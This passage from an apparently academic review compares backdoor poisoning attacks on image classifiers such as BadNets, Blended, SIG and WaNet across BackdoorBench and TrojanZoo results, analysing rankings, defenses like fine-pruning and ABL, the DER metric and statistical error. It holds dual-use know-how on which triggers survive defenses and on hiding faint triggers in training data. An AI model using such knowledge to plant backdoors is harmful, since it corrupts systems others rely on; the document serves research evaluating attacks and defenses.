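No attack is strongest in every setting. Blended leads or ties for the lead in 12 settings, SIG leads in six, Input-aware in five and LF in two. In ten settings the top two attacks are within two points of each other, but the leader also varies across the 11 settings where the lead is more than five points. Blended, SIG and Input-aware each lead in three of those, and LF leads in two.

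One reason to give this variety less weight is that EfficientNet-B3 trained badly, and its results are too erratic to show much about which attack is better. Its clean accuracy was only 64.69% even without poison. At a 0.1% poison rate, where just 50 images differ from the originals, its clean accuracy ranged from 54.96% to 66.63% across the six data-poisoning attacks. SIG's ASR on this network was 41.69% at a 0.1% poison rate but 3.87% at 1%.

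Input-aware's attacker also controls the training. Excluding Input-aware, WaNet and the EfficientNet-B3 results, Blended leads or ties for the lead in 15 of the 20 remaining settings. SIG leads in the other five, but by more than four points only once. First place among data-poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 is therefore fairly stable.

Some pairs are stable too. Blended beats both BadNets and WaNet in all 25 settings. WaNet comes last in 16 of them, although its attacker has more access than the attackers in most of the other methods. These results fit a moderate version of the second view, in which some attacks are usually better but many pairs change places. They don't fit an extreme version, in which no attack can be called stronger than another without specifying the setting. LC and BadNets show how large the change between settings can be.

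Someone who favors the first view could object that a competent attacker would adjust LC's parameters for VGG-19 instead of keeping them fixed, and that the reversal might then disappear. Wu and colleagues reply that nobody has a rule for choosing good values in practice, and that sensitivity to them is itself a weakness of an attack. Their reply is more convincing for data-poisoning attacks, where the attacker may not know which network the victim will train. An attacker using Input-aware or WaNet is assumed to know the network, so fixed parameters may understate the strength of those two attacks.

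### Rankings after a defense

So far, nobody has tried to remove the backdoor. When someone does, the order changes again, and different defenses change it differently. Four of the defenses in BackdoorBench work as follows:

- Fine-tuning trains the finished network a little longer on a small set of clean images, here 5% of the training data.
- Fine-pruning first removes units that stay inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes.
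- Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that sends images of every class to the same answer, and repairs the network only if it finds one.
- Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) looks for training images that the network learns suspiciously fast, then makes the network unlearn them.

These are the ASRs on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 at a 10% poison rate:

| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | ABL |
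|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.92% | 96.11% | 99.26% | 99.92% | 0.73% |
| LC | 99.92% | 11.34% | 0.44% | 6.99% | 0.00% |
| LF | 99.28% | 78.44% | 98.97% | 1.41% | 0.21% |
| SIG | 98.27% | 2.37% | 26.20% | 98.27% | 0.00% |
| Input-aware | 98.26% | 1.72% | 0.04% | 0.76% | 90.16% |
| SSBA | 97.86% | 74.79% | 83.50% | 0.58% | 0.00% |
| BadNets | 95.03% | 1.48% | 57.13% | 1.27% | 0.00% |
| WaNet | 89.73% | 17.10% | 1.09% | 7.53% | 0.00% |

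Without a defense, seven of the eight attacks are within five points of each other. Fine-tuning spreads them from 1% to 96%. LC drops from a tie for first place to fifth, and WaNet rises from last to fourth. Kendall's tau between the two columns is about 0.4, so the ranking without a defense only weakly predicts which backdoors survive fine-tuning.

An attack's rank after fine-tuning is also a poor guide to its rank after the other defenses. BadNets ranks last after fine-tuning but fourth after fine-pruning. Input-aware has almost no effect after the first three defenses, yet it is the only attack that survives ABL. However, ABL also cut that model's clean accuracy to 63.19%, which its owner would notice.

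Neural Cleanse left Blended and SIG unchanged, which suggests that it found no trigger and made no repair. Trigger size may partly explain this, because Neural Cleanse looks for small triggers and these two cover the whole image. But so do LF and SSBA, and Neural Cleanse removed both. Wu and colleagues found that whether this defense detects a backdoor varies a lot with the random seed.

The effect of a defense also depends on the rest of the setting. Fine-tuning reduced LC to 11.34% at a 10% poison rate but left it at 96.34% at 5%. Blended outperformed BadNets in all 25 undefended settings, but on MobileNetV3-Large at a 10% poison rate, fine-pruning cut Blended to 1.46% and left BadNets at 93.97%.

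That case is unusual, however. BadNets and Blended both date from 2017, and Wu and colleagues report in the 2024 version that most defenses removed BadNets easily while Blended held up against most of them on all four datasets. They based this on one network, PreAct-ResNet18, and one poison rate, 5%. In the 2022 results for the same network and rate on CIFAR-10, the two attacks were only 11 points apart before any defense, but seven of the nine defenses cut BadNets below 20% and seven left Blended above 98%.

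A model can have a low ASR after a defense and still misclassify most triggered images. In the table above, fine-pruning reduced LC's ASR to 0.44%, but the model classified only 13.32% of triggered images correctly. After the same defense, BadNets had an ASR of 57.13%, and the model classified 41.62% of triggered images correctly. BadNets was therefore the stronger attack by ASR, but LC's trigger caused more mistakes overall.

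### The defense effectiveness rate as a ranking

Wu and colleagues summarize a defense's performance with the defense effectiveness rate (DER), which combines the fall in ASR with the fall in clean accuracy. Write $S_0$ and $S_1$ for the ASR before and after the defense, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ for the clean accuracy, all as fractions. Then

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\,S_0-S_1) - \max(0,\,A_0-A_1) + 1}{2}$$

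The score runs from 0 to 1. A defense that removes a perfect backdoor without lowering clean accuracy scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. It's a sensible way to compare defenses against the same attack in the same setting, because they all start from the same $S_0$ and $A_0$.

Attacks don't all start from the same place, so using DER to rank them causes trouble. It is tempting to read a low score as a sign of a resistant attack. Suppose a defense costs no clean accuracy and cuts one attack from 99% to 2% and another from 10% to 2%. The scores are

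$$\frac{0.97 + 1}{2} = 0.985 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.08 + 1}{2} = 0.54$$

Both attacks end up equally dead. The second looks far more resistant only because it hardly worked to begin with.

This happens in real results too. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 at a 0.5% poison rate, fine-tuning lowered WaNet's ASR from 1.12% to 0.76% and Blended's from 93.30% to 90.68%. The DER is 0.502 for WaNet and 0.512 for Blended. Ranking the attacks by DER would put WaNet ahead, although its backdoor had failed before the defense began and Blended's still worked about 90% of the time after it.

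A defense can also get a low DER by greatly reducing the model's clean accuracy. On VGG-19 at a 5% poison rate, DBD reduced BadNets' attack success rate from 94.36% to zero, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 89.83% to 10%, about the level of random guessing. Its DER was 0.57, close to the 0.54 of the failed attack above. Wu and colleagues found much lower DERs for most defenses on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets, which could be due to surviving backdoors or a larger loss of clean accuracy.

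It is safer to rank attacks under a defense by the ASR that remains, alongside the ASR before the defense and the clean accuracy before and after. By these measures, Blended's reputation for resistance is justified on CIFAR-10. At a 5% poison rate on PreAct-ResNet18, its ASR was 99.61% before any defense and 98.78% after fine-tuning, which reduced clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

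## The view that many reported orders are products of measurement

Both views so far take the reported scores at face value. A third view is that many differences between attacks come from how researchers measured them, and would change if someone repeated the tests or gave every attack an equally strong trigger. In the formula from the previous section, each reported score then has one more part:

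$$\text{reported ASR}(a,s) = m + d_a + e_s + g_{a,s} + \varepsilon_{a,s}$$

The error term, $\varepsilon_{a,s}$, is the effect of chance on a particular run. It depends on the test images, the network's random starting weights and which training images the attacker poisoned. BackdoorBench mostly trains one network per attack and setting, so its results show only the sum of $g_{a,s}$ and $\varepsilon_{a,s}$. When an attack does badly in a single run, nobody can tell from that run whether the attack is poorly suited to the setting or was unlucky.

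Benchmark developers make parts of this argument, but none of them endorses the full view. Pang and colleagues complain that earlier papers tested TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor with different triggers, datasets and networks, which makes the results hard to compare. Wu and colleagues, who built BackdoorBench because of the same problem, add that attack results often vary a lot when researchers repeat the experiments. Abad and colleagues raise similar concerns about tests of defenses. How much of the published order these problems explain depends on the size of the errors.

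### What 1,000 test images can show

On CIFAR-10, with a 3×3 trigger at transparency 0.8, Pang and colleagues report an ASR of 74.3% for ABE and 72.4% for BadNets. Each score rests on 10 networks and 100 triggered images per network. If $p$ is the ASR as a fraction and $n$ the number of images, the standard error (the typical size of the error from the choice of images) is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

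This gives a standard error of 1.4 points for each attack. The errors of two separate scores combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, slightly more than ABE's lead of 1.9. If the two attacks were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three. The error could be somewhat smaller if both attacks were tested on the same images. ABE also leads on CIFAR-100, by 67.9% to 64.5%, which is a hint that its advantage is real, but that lead is also less than twice its standard error.

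The calculation leaves out differences between trained networks. Two networks trained on the same poisoned data from different starting weights won't have exactly the same ASR. If the ASR varies between networks with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a benchmark averages over $k$ networks, the standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench have opposite weaknesses here. The table shows the standard error of the difference between two attacks that both score about 73% on CIFAR-10. The last column assumes a $\sigma$ of 5 points for illustration.

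| Suite | Networks per score | Test images per score | Error from images alone | Error if networks also vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanZoo | 10 | 1,000 | 2.0 points | 3.0 points |
| BackdoorBench | 1 | 9,000 | 0.7 points | 7.1 points |

BackdoorBench's scores look more precise because they use nine times as many images, but extra images can't make up for having only one network. The true $\sigma$ probably differs between attacks. Pang and colleagues report standard deviations for the fall in ASR after a defense, which for fine-pruning are 1.8 points for BadNets and 9.3 for ABE. The defense contributes some of that variation, so these figures are only a rough guide to undefended networks.

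### Two scores for the same attack

Reflection is a more serious problem for TrojanZoo's ranking. Pang and colleagues report that it has an ASR of 52.1% in their comparison of datasets, but 79.2% in their tests of fine-tuning, trigger shape, training from scratch and ways of mixing poisoned with clean data. Reflection is 20.3 points below BadNets with the lower score and 6.8 points above it with the higher one.

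The five tables probably use the same settings, though their descriptions don't make this obvious. BadNets, TrojanNN, Latent Backdoor and IMC have exactly the same scores in all five, which would be very unlikely if the settings differed. The dataset comparison specifies a 3×3 trigger at transparency 0.8. Three of the other tables give no transparency, and the caption of the table on mixing says the trigger was opaque. That caption is probably wrong, since BadNets scores about 94% with an opaque trigger elsewhere, not 72.4%.

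The gap between Reflection's two scores is about 13 standard errors, so the choice of test images can't explain it. It could come from a copying error, or from a second run with a different trigger, since the attack selects its reflections from a pool of candidate pictures. Reflection's 42.8% on CIFAR-100 is 9 points below the lower score and 36 below the higher one. The lower score fits better, because BadNets, TrojanNN and ABE each lost between 2 and 8 points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100.

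This discrepancy is enough to remove a rank reversal. In the earlier Kendall's tau example, BadNets and Reflection swapped places between CIFAR-10 and the ten-class ImageNet. With the 79.2% score, Reflection beats BadNets on both datasets, and tau rises from 0.33 to 1.

### Scores near the top and bottom

Some orders carry almost no information even when every score is accurate. With a 7×7 trigger at transparency 0.8 on the ten-class ImageNet, six of TrojanZoo's attacks score between 11.2% and 12.0%. Guessing would give about 10%, and the standard error of a difference is about 1.4 points. The scores show that IMC works, at 96.6%, and the other six attacks don't, but they give almost no reason to rank ABE second and Reflection last.

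Rankings can also rest on very small differences when attacks almost always succeed. At a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18 in BackdoorBench, Blended failed on about 7 of the 9,000 images and LF on about 65. That difference might well hold up in a second run, but an attacker would have little reason to care about it. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Abad and colleagues found both extremes, with success rates of almost 100% for BadNets and Blended and below 0.2% for Narcissus.

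Kendall's tau ignores the size of the gaps between attacks' scores, so two easy settings can have a low tau even if every attack works almost perfectly in both.

Researchers can spread the scores out by using fainter triggers or lower poison rates. But sampling error is largest for scores in the middle of the range, because $p(1-p)$ peaks when the ASR is 50%. Results there may also vary more between training runs, since a small change can determine whether the network learns the trigger. The settings that separate attacks best are therefore likely to need the most repeated runs.

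### Unequal triggers

Repeating a test doesn't help if one attack has a stronger trigger than another. Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters by changing one parameter of an attack at a time. These are their undefended results for BadNets and SIG on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18:

| BadNets patch | BadNets ASR | SIG waves across the image | SIG ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 64.61% | 1 | 48.31% |
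| 2×2 | 90.23% | 2 | 83.22% |
| 3×3 (default) | 95.03% | 3 | 90.11% |
| 4×4 | 96.94% | 4 | 97.16% |
| 5×5 | 97.87% | 5 | 97.18% |

The table doesn't list a poison rate, but its result for the 3×3 patch is identical to the BadNets result at 10% in both ASR and clean accuracy. At that rate, all eight attacks in the suite were within about ten points of each other with their default triggers. Changing the patch moved BadNets by 33 points, and changing the wave moved SIG by 49. SIG beats BadNets by about three points with the default triggers (six waves for SIG), but BadNets would lead by about seven if SIG used three waves and BadNets used a 4×4 patch.

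The same tests contain another unexplained discrepancy. Input-aware scored 98.26% in the main results at a 10% poison rate, but 89.22% in these tests at the trigger density listed as its default. If the poison rate was the same, that difference alone would move Input-aware from fifth of the eight attacks to last.

Wu and colleagues later ran similar tests on eight attacks and concluded that most are sensitive to a few critical parameters. Patch size strongly affected BadNets, and so did the blending ratio for Blended. LC's ASR fell sharply once they made its patch faint enough. WaNet depended mainly on the size of the grid that controls how the image bends. Below a certain grid size, its ASR stayed low regardless of the other parameter they varied. WaNet's many last places in the 2022 results may therefore partly reflect weak warp settings.

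It is hard to give every attack an equally strong trigger because strength has no single measure. Suppose a white 3×3 patch changes each pixel it covers by 127 brightness levels, and a faint overlay changes all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by 16. The overlay makes about 14 times as much total change, but its Euclidean distance from the original image (the square root of the summed squared changes) is only about a third larger. The patch's largest change to any one pixel is about eight times the overlay's. A benchmark could equalize triggers by any of these measures and get a different ranking each time.

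The attacker can also use a different trigger at test time than in the training data. Wu and colleagues found that a network trained on a 10% overlay also responded to overlays of 20% and 30%. An attacker could therefore hide a faint trigger in the training data and use a stronger one later. A benchmark that uses the same trigger for training and testing would understate what that attacker can do.

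### Which images the attacker poisons

Most benchmarks pick the images to poison at random. Wu and colleagues compared random selection with three methods that first train a network on clean data. These methods then poison the images for which the network has the lowest confidence in the correct label, the most even spread of confidence over the classes, or the smallest gap in confidence between its top two classes. The researchers tested BadNets, Blended, LF and SSBA on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with PreAct-ResNet18.

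At a 1% poison rate, random choice and the smallest-gap method generally did better than the other two. At 10%, most of the methods gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, these rates mean 500 and 5,000 poisoned images, and a few unusual images may matter less in the larger set, which would explain the difference. The choice of method would probably matter even more at 0.1%, where only 50 images are poisoned, but the experiment didn't include that rate.

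The result shows that an attack's score at a low poison rate depends on which images the attacker poisoned as well as on the trigger. It doesn't directly measure how much scores vary between random choices of images, because the two weaker methods deliberately pick unusual ones. A fair comparison would give each dirty-label attack the same images to poison, or average over several random choices. Clean-label attacks can't use the same images, because they can alter only images from the target class.

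### What the 2025 review found

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences, and recorded the datasets, networks, attacks, poison rates and measures in each. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences reported ASR and only 48% reported clean accuracy, compared with 80% and 39% at security conferences. Many also left out the ASR before the defense. Anyone who uses these papers to rank the attacks that survive a defense often can't tell whether the defense removed a backdoor, ruined the model or faced an attack that had never worked.

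They then tested 16 defenses themselves, using five attacks, four networks and three datasets, at poison rates from 0.5% to 20% and with no attack. Of more than 3,000 experiments, 2,798 succeeded, and these took over 170 days of computing time. They used each defense's default parameters, which they consider the only fair and realistic choice, but they concede that this probably made several defenses look worse than they are. Some attacks may appear to resist a defense in these results only because the defense was badly tuned.

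To measure the effect of chance, they ran the same test ten times, using BadNets at a 0.5% poison rate on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy stayed stable under most defenses, but attack success rate (ASR) varied widely under more than half of them. These scores were taken after a defense, so they don't measure how much BadNets itself varies, but they suggest that ranking attacks by how well they survive defenses requires more repeated runs than ranking them without defenses.

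Abad and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat their experiments, report the spread along with the average, and put the same effort into tuning every method they compare. They suggest the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, as one measure of spread. It works poorly for attack success rate, because a failed attack that varies between 1% and 3% gets a far higher value than a successful one that varies between 94% and 96%. The spread in percentage points is easier to interpret.

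Computing time is an obstacle to following this advice, since running every experiment in the review five times would have taken about 850 days.

### How much survives a second run

The best evidence against these worries comes from BackdoorBench's five-seed runs on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. The runs covered all five poison rates, both without a defense and with seven defenses. The curves of ASR against poison rate kept almost the same shape, and the standard deviations were mostly small.

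The two exceptions both occurred under defenses. ABL flags a fixed 1% of the training images as suspicious, and at low poison rates the number of poisoned images among them varied a lot between runs. Neural Cleanse's detection depends heavily on the seed, and the ASR after the defense was either much lower or still high. Averaging over such runs can be misleading, because an average ASR of 50% may mean that half of the backdoors survived intact and the other half disappeared.

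Wu and colleagues later remarked that attack results often fluctuate a lot, which is hard to reconcile with these small deviations. They gave no figures, so the five-seed results deserve more weight for this dataset and network. Those results provide little evidence about VGG-19 or EfficientNet-B3.

Some gaps are also too large for luck to explain, though it is a good explanation for leads of a few points. For example, Blended leads BadNets by 55 points at a 0.1% poison rate on PreAct-ResNet18. Even if each attack's score had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the standard deviation of the difference would be only about 14 points. Unequal trigger strength could still explain the gap, since Blended's faint picture over the whole image is a very different trigger from BadNets' small patch.

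### A test for a real rank reversal

A convincing reversal needs two reliable leads, one for each attack, and not just a change in the gap between them. A practical test would go as follows:

1. Choose each attack's trigger and tuning procedure in advance, and use them in both settings.
2. Train at least five networks per attack in each setting, with new starting weights and a new choice of poisoned images each time.
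3. Check that attack A's lead in one setting and attack B's lead in the other are both more than about twice their standard errors. With five networks per attack, 2.3 times is a better threshold.
4. Disregard the reversal if either lead is too small to matter to an attacker, or if both attacks failed in one of the settings.
5. If the pair came from a search through many results, confirm it with new runs. Eight attacks in 25 settings offer 8,400 chances to find a reversal.

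If scores vary between networks with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each attack is tested on five networks, one attack's lead over another has a standard error of 3.2 points. Each lead would then have to be more than about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance.

None of the reversals discussed so far has enough repeated runs for the full test, but we can calculate how stable the scores would have to be for each reversal to pass the third step. The table uses twice the standard error as the threshold.

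| Reversal | Lead in one setting | Lead in the other | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets and Reflection, CIFAR-10 and ten-class ImageNet (TrojanZoo) | BadNets by 20.3 points, or Reflection by 6.8 | Reflection by 4.6 | No, unless the lower CIFAR-10 score for Reflection is correct |
| IMC and BadNets, square and scattered triggers (TrojanZoo) | IMC by 27.6 | BadNets by 3.1 | Only if networks vary by less than about 3 points |
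| LC and BadNets at a 1% poison rate, PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19 (BackdoorBench) | LC by 15.9 | BadNets by 71.2 | Yes, if networks vary by less than about 5.6 points |

The reversal between LC and BadNets is the best supported of the three. LC's lead on PreAct-ResNet18 is the less certain of the two leads, but the five-seed runs suggest that scores there are fairly stable. BackdoorBench has no such runs for VGG-19, although scores there would have to vary by about 25 points to put BadNets' lead in doubt.

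## Whether the order changes with the dataset

Only one of the reversals in the last section involved a change of dataset, and it disappears if Reflection's higher CIFAR-10 score is correct. Datasets can differ in the number of classes, the image size, the number of images per class and the share of each image the trigger covers, all at once. Any of these could change the order of the attacks, so it helps to compare datasets that differ in as few of them as possible.

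### Ten classes against a hundred

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a good pair to start with. Both have 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels, but CIFAR-100 divides them among ten times as many classes. Pang and colleagues ran their eight attacks on both with the same 3×3 trigger at transparency 0.8:

| Attack | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMC | 100.0% | 98.8% | −1.2 |
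| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 97.8% | −2.2 |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 89.8% | −1.7 |
| ABE | 74.3% | 67.9% | −6.4 |
| BadNets | 72.4% | 64.5% | −7.9 |
| Reflection | 52.1% | 42.8% | −9.3 |
| Targeted-Backdoor | 11.5% | 23.4% | +11.9 |
| ESB | 10.3% | 1.0% | −9.3 |

Most scores fall, but the order stays the same apart from the tie at the top. Because of that tie, Kendall's tau needs its corrected form. With $P$ pairs in total, of which $T_1$ are tied in one ranking and $T_2$ in the other,

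$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - T_1)(P - T_2)}}$$

The eight attacks form 28 pairs. Of these, 27 are in the same order on both datasets and one is tied on CIFAR-10, so tau is 27/√(27 × 28), or 0.98. Using Reflection's other CIFAR-10 score, 79.2%, would move it above ABE and BadNets there and lower tau to 0.84.

Pang and colleagues conclude that more classes make an attack harder, because the trigger has to pull images from all of them into the target class. But part of the drop in scores from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 may come from counting target-class images among the trials, which raises scores more on CIFAR-10. Without those images, BadNets would score about 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.1% on CIFAR-100, a drop of 5.2 points instead of 7.9. ESB's score wouldn't drop at all, since the attack fails on both datasets. Targeted-Backdoor's score would rise from about 2% to 23%, contrary to their explanation.

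GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes and images the same size as CIFAR-10's, also counts against it. Wu and colleagues found that a single-pixel BadNets patch had an ASR of 92.25% on GTSRB and 64.61% on CIFAR-10, both with PreAct-ResNet18. With VGG-19, the scores were 89.01% and 76.44%. For patches of 3×3 pixels or more, the two datasets were within 1.3 points of each other on both networks. The single-pixel gap may exist because a white pixel stands out more against a dark street scene, but nobody has tested this.

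The number of classes seems to affect how well a model recovers after a defense. Wu and colleagues measured how often a repaired model gives a triggered image its correct label instead of another wrong one. Recovery was best on CIFAR-10, then GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which is also their order from fewest classes to most. Some of this is unavoidable, because a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on clean Tiny ImageNet is right only 57.81% of the time and a repaired one will rarely do better. But GTSRB models recovered less well than CIFAR-10 models even though clean accuracy is higher on GTSRB (98.11%) than on CIFAR-10 (93.65%).

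### Larger images with the same trigger

A comparison between CIFAR-10 and TrojanZoo's ten-class ImageNet subset keeps the number of classes fixed and makes the images seven times as wide. At first sight the order changes completely. ESB is last on CIFAR-10 at 10.3% and first on ImageNet at 100%. Of the 28 pairs of attacks, 16 agree, 11 disagree and one is tied, which gives

$$\tau = \frac{16 - 11}{\sqrt{27 \times 28}} \approx 0.18$$

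ESB accounts for seven of the 11 disagreements. Without it, 16 pairs agree and four disagree, and tau rises to about 0.6.

But the trigger was faint on CIFAR-10 and opaque on ImageNet. To separate the effect of the dataset from that of transparency, we need CIFAR-10 scores with an opaque trigger. Pang and colleagues report such scores in their tests of defenses, measured before any defense was applied. They don't give the transparency there, but ESB scored 100%, and it works only when its trigger is almost opaque. The table compares those scores with the ImageNet ones and adds scores on VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs from which they used 20 people as classes.

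| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Ten-class ImageNet, 3×3 trigger | VGGFace2, 25×25 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESB | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| IMC | 100.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| TrojanNN | 99.9% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| Reflection | 99.8% | 94.6% | 92.3% |
| Targeted-Backdoor | 96.7% | 82.8% | 88.8% |
| ABE | 95.3% | 82.6% | 72.7% |
| BadNets | 93.3% | 90.0% | 85.6% |

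When the triggers are opaque on both datasets, tau is 0.79 between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.87 between CIFAR-10 and VGGFace2, and 0.93 between ImageNet and VGGFace2. The same five attacks rank highest on all three datasets, in the same order except for ties.

When only the trigger's transparency changes on CIFAR-10, tau between the faint and opaque rankings is 0.27, almost as low as the 0.18 that seemed to come from changing the dataset. (With Reflection's higher score for the faint trigger, the two values are 0.42 and 0.33.) Most of the apparent effect of ImageNet therefore came from transparency.

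The main remaining change in order involves BadNets, which is last on CIFAR-10 but beats ABE by 7.4 points on ImageNet and 12.9 on VGGFace2. ABE's lead on CIFAR-10 is 2.0 points, slightly less than twice the standard error from the choice of test images. In another test from the same paper, BadNets scored 94.5% on CIFAR-10 with an opaque trigger, which would reduce the lead to 0.8 points. The reversal therefore isn't convincing, but the gap between the two attacks probably does change with the dataset.

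### How much of the image the trigger covers

A 3×3 patch covers 0.88% of a CIFAR-10 image but 0.018% of a 224×224 image. Keeping the patch the same size in pixels therefore makes it about 49 times smaller relative to the image.

Trigger area hardly seems to matter for opaque triggers. The VGGFace2 trigger covers about 69 times as much of the image as the ImageNet one, yet five of the eight attacks scored either no higher on VGGFace2 or less than a tenth of a point higher. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of area, but a large effect would probably have shown up.

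With a faint trigger, however, the attacks did differ on the ten-class ImageNet, where only IMC worked with a 7×7 trigger at transparency 0.8. That trigger covers the same share of a 224×224 image as one pixel covers on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues report that every attack failed on CIFAR-10 with a one-pixel trigger at this transparency. The ImageNet failures may therefore have more to do with trigger size than with the difficulty of the photographs. A trigger would have to be 21×21 pixels to cover the same share as CIFAR-10's 3×3 patch.

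IMC tied with Latent Backdoor on CIFAR-10 but led it by 85 points on ImageNet, which is a large change in the gap but not a reversal. IMC may have succeeded here and failed with the single pixel because 49 pixels give it far more to adjust.

Patch size also complicates BackdoorBench's comparison of datasets. Wu and colleagues compared CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet using PreAct-ResNet18 at a 5% poison rate. Of the eight attacks, Blended's ASR varied least across the datasets and BadNets' varied most. BadNets did worse on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, then recovered on Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater complexity of CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, and the recovery to a larger patch. A Blended trigger covers the whole image at any size, so it doesn't need to be enlarged separately.

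BadNets might have ranked lower on Tiny ImageNet if the researchers had kept its patch at 3×3 pixels. The training recipe also changed between datasets. They trained for 100 epochs on the two CIFAR datasets, 50 on GTSRB and 200 on Tiny ImageNet, where they also used a different learning-rate schedule.

Their parameter tests give a closer look at one pair of attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. These are the results for BadNets and Input-aware with default triggers:

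| Network | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | BadNets 95.03%, Input-aware 89.22% | BadNets 94.84%, Input-aware 97.36% |
| VGG-19 | BadNets 95.77%, Input-aware 96.77% | BadNets 94.52%, Input-aware 88.97% |

The order reverses on both networks, but in opposite directions, which is hard to explain by any property of traffic signs. Input-aware has two conflicting scores on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. Using the other score, 98.26%, puts it first on both datasets and removes the first reversal. As Wu and colleagues raised the density of its trigger in equal steps on GTSRB with VGG-19, its ASR went from 88.97% to 60.09%, 89.63%, 86.45% and then 67.77%. A denser trigger shouldn't alternately help and hurt, so much of the movement is probably chance, and BadNets' 5.6-point lead there means little.

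### How many images the attacker poisons

Two datasets with the same poison rate can contain very different numbers of poisoned images. Wu and colleagues tested BadNets and Blended on the full thousand-class ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18 at a poison rate of 0.1%. That rate poisons about 1,300 images, compared with 50 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and poison rate | Poisoned images | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
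| CIFAR-10, 0.1% | 50 | 1.23% | 56.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 500 | 74.73% | 94.88% |
| ImageNet, 0.1% | About 1,300 | 75.86% | 98.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 2,500 | 88.74% | 99.62% |

At an equal poison rate, both attacks look far stronger on ImageNet. When the results are sorted by the number of poisoned images, the ImageNet scores fall between those for CIFAR-10. Two attacks are too few to establish a rule, and the image size changed as well, but the number of poisoned images predicts these scores much better than the poison rate does. Blended leads in every row, so the order doesn't change, but its lead shrinks from 55 points to 11. Someone comparing datasets at a 0.1% poison rate could easily mistake this for an effect of the photographs.

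The size of the target class matters too for a clean-label attack, and not only because it limits the poison rate. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests at a 0.3% poison rate, Narcissus beat BadNets on Tiny ImageNet but lost badly to it on CIFAR-100. Both datasets have 500 images per class, but Tiny ImageNet is twice as large, so 0.3% of it is 300 images, or 60% of the target class. On CIFAR-100 it is 150 images, or 30%. This difference may have caused the reversal, although image size could also explain it. Running Narcissus on CIFAR-100 at 0.6% would help distinguish the two explanations.

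### Moving a backdoor to another dataset

In the experiments so far, each attacker trained and tested on the same dataset. Pang and colleagues also tested what happens when the victim adapts a backdoored network to a new dataset. The attacker trains the network on the ten-class ImageNet. The victim keeps the layers that turn an image into features and trains the system for CIFAR-10. The trigger is always an opaque 3×3 patch.

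| Attack | ASR on ImageNet | ASR after the move to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| IMC | 98.4% | 14.3% |
| Latent Backdoor | 97.4% | 10.0% |
| TrojanNN | 95.2% | 26.9% |
| Reflection | 94.6% | 11.0% |
| BadNets | 90.0% | 77.0% |

BadNets goes from last to first, and tau between the two columns is −0.4. The exact value means little, since Latent Backdoor and Reflection are both at the level of guessing and their order is arbitrary. But with ten networks per attack, chance is very unlikely to explain BadNets' lead of 50 points over TrojanNN.

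Pang and colleagues suggest that the stronger attacks fit the trigger and the network so closely to the original data that they stop working on other data. They also think a network trained on complex photographs keeps useful features, including those that respond to the trigger, when it moves to simpler photographs. Most attacks failed in the other direction, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, and TrojanNN fell to 7.8%.

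Latent Backdoor was built to survive retraining, but it may have failed because its trigger is tied to the original target class. If the victim's dataset doesn't contain that class, the trigger may no longer lead to any particular answer. BadNets doesn't aim for a particular internal representation, so it may depend less on the original classes.

This is the clearest case in TrojanZoo of a dataset change reversing the order, but it is narrower than a usual ranking. It applies to an attacker who publishes a network without knowing what others will use it for, and does not show which attack works best on CIFAR-10 when the attacker has CIFAR-10 to begin with.

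### Digits, small photographs and ImageNet

The largest reversals come from the 2025 review, in which Abad and colleagues ran five attacks without a defense on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet. Each score in the table is an average, and the averages for Narcissus cover fewer poison rates than those for the other attacks.

| Dataset | Network | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | AdvDoor | Narcissus |
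|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 99.91% | 100.0% | 56.41% | 5.85% | 0.07% |
| MNIST | VGG-19 | 99.98% | 99.99% | 99.33% | 2.74% | 0.13% |
| MNIST | DenseNet-121 | 99.99% | 100.0% | 99.92% | 4.65% | 0.08% |
| MNIST | ViT-B/16 | 99.96% | 99.96% | 54.36% | 2.84% | 0.17% |
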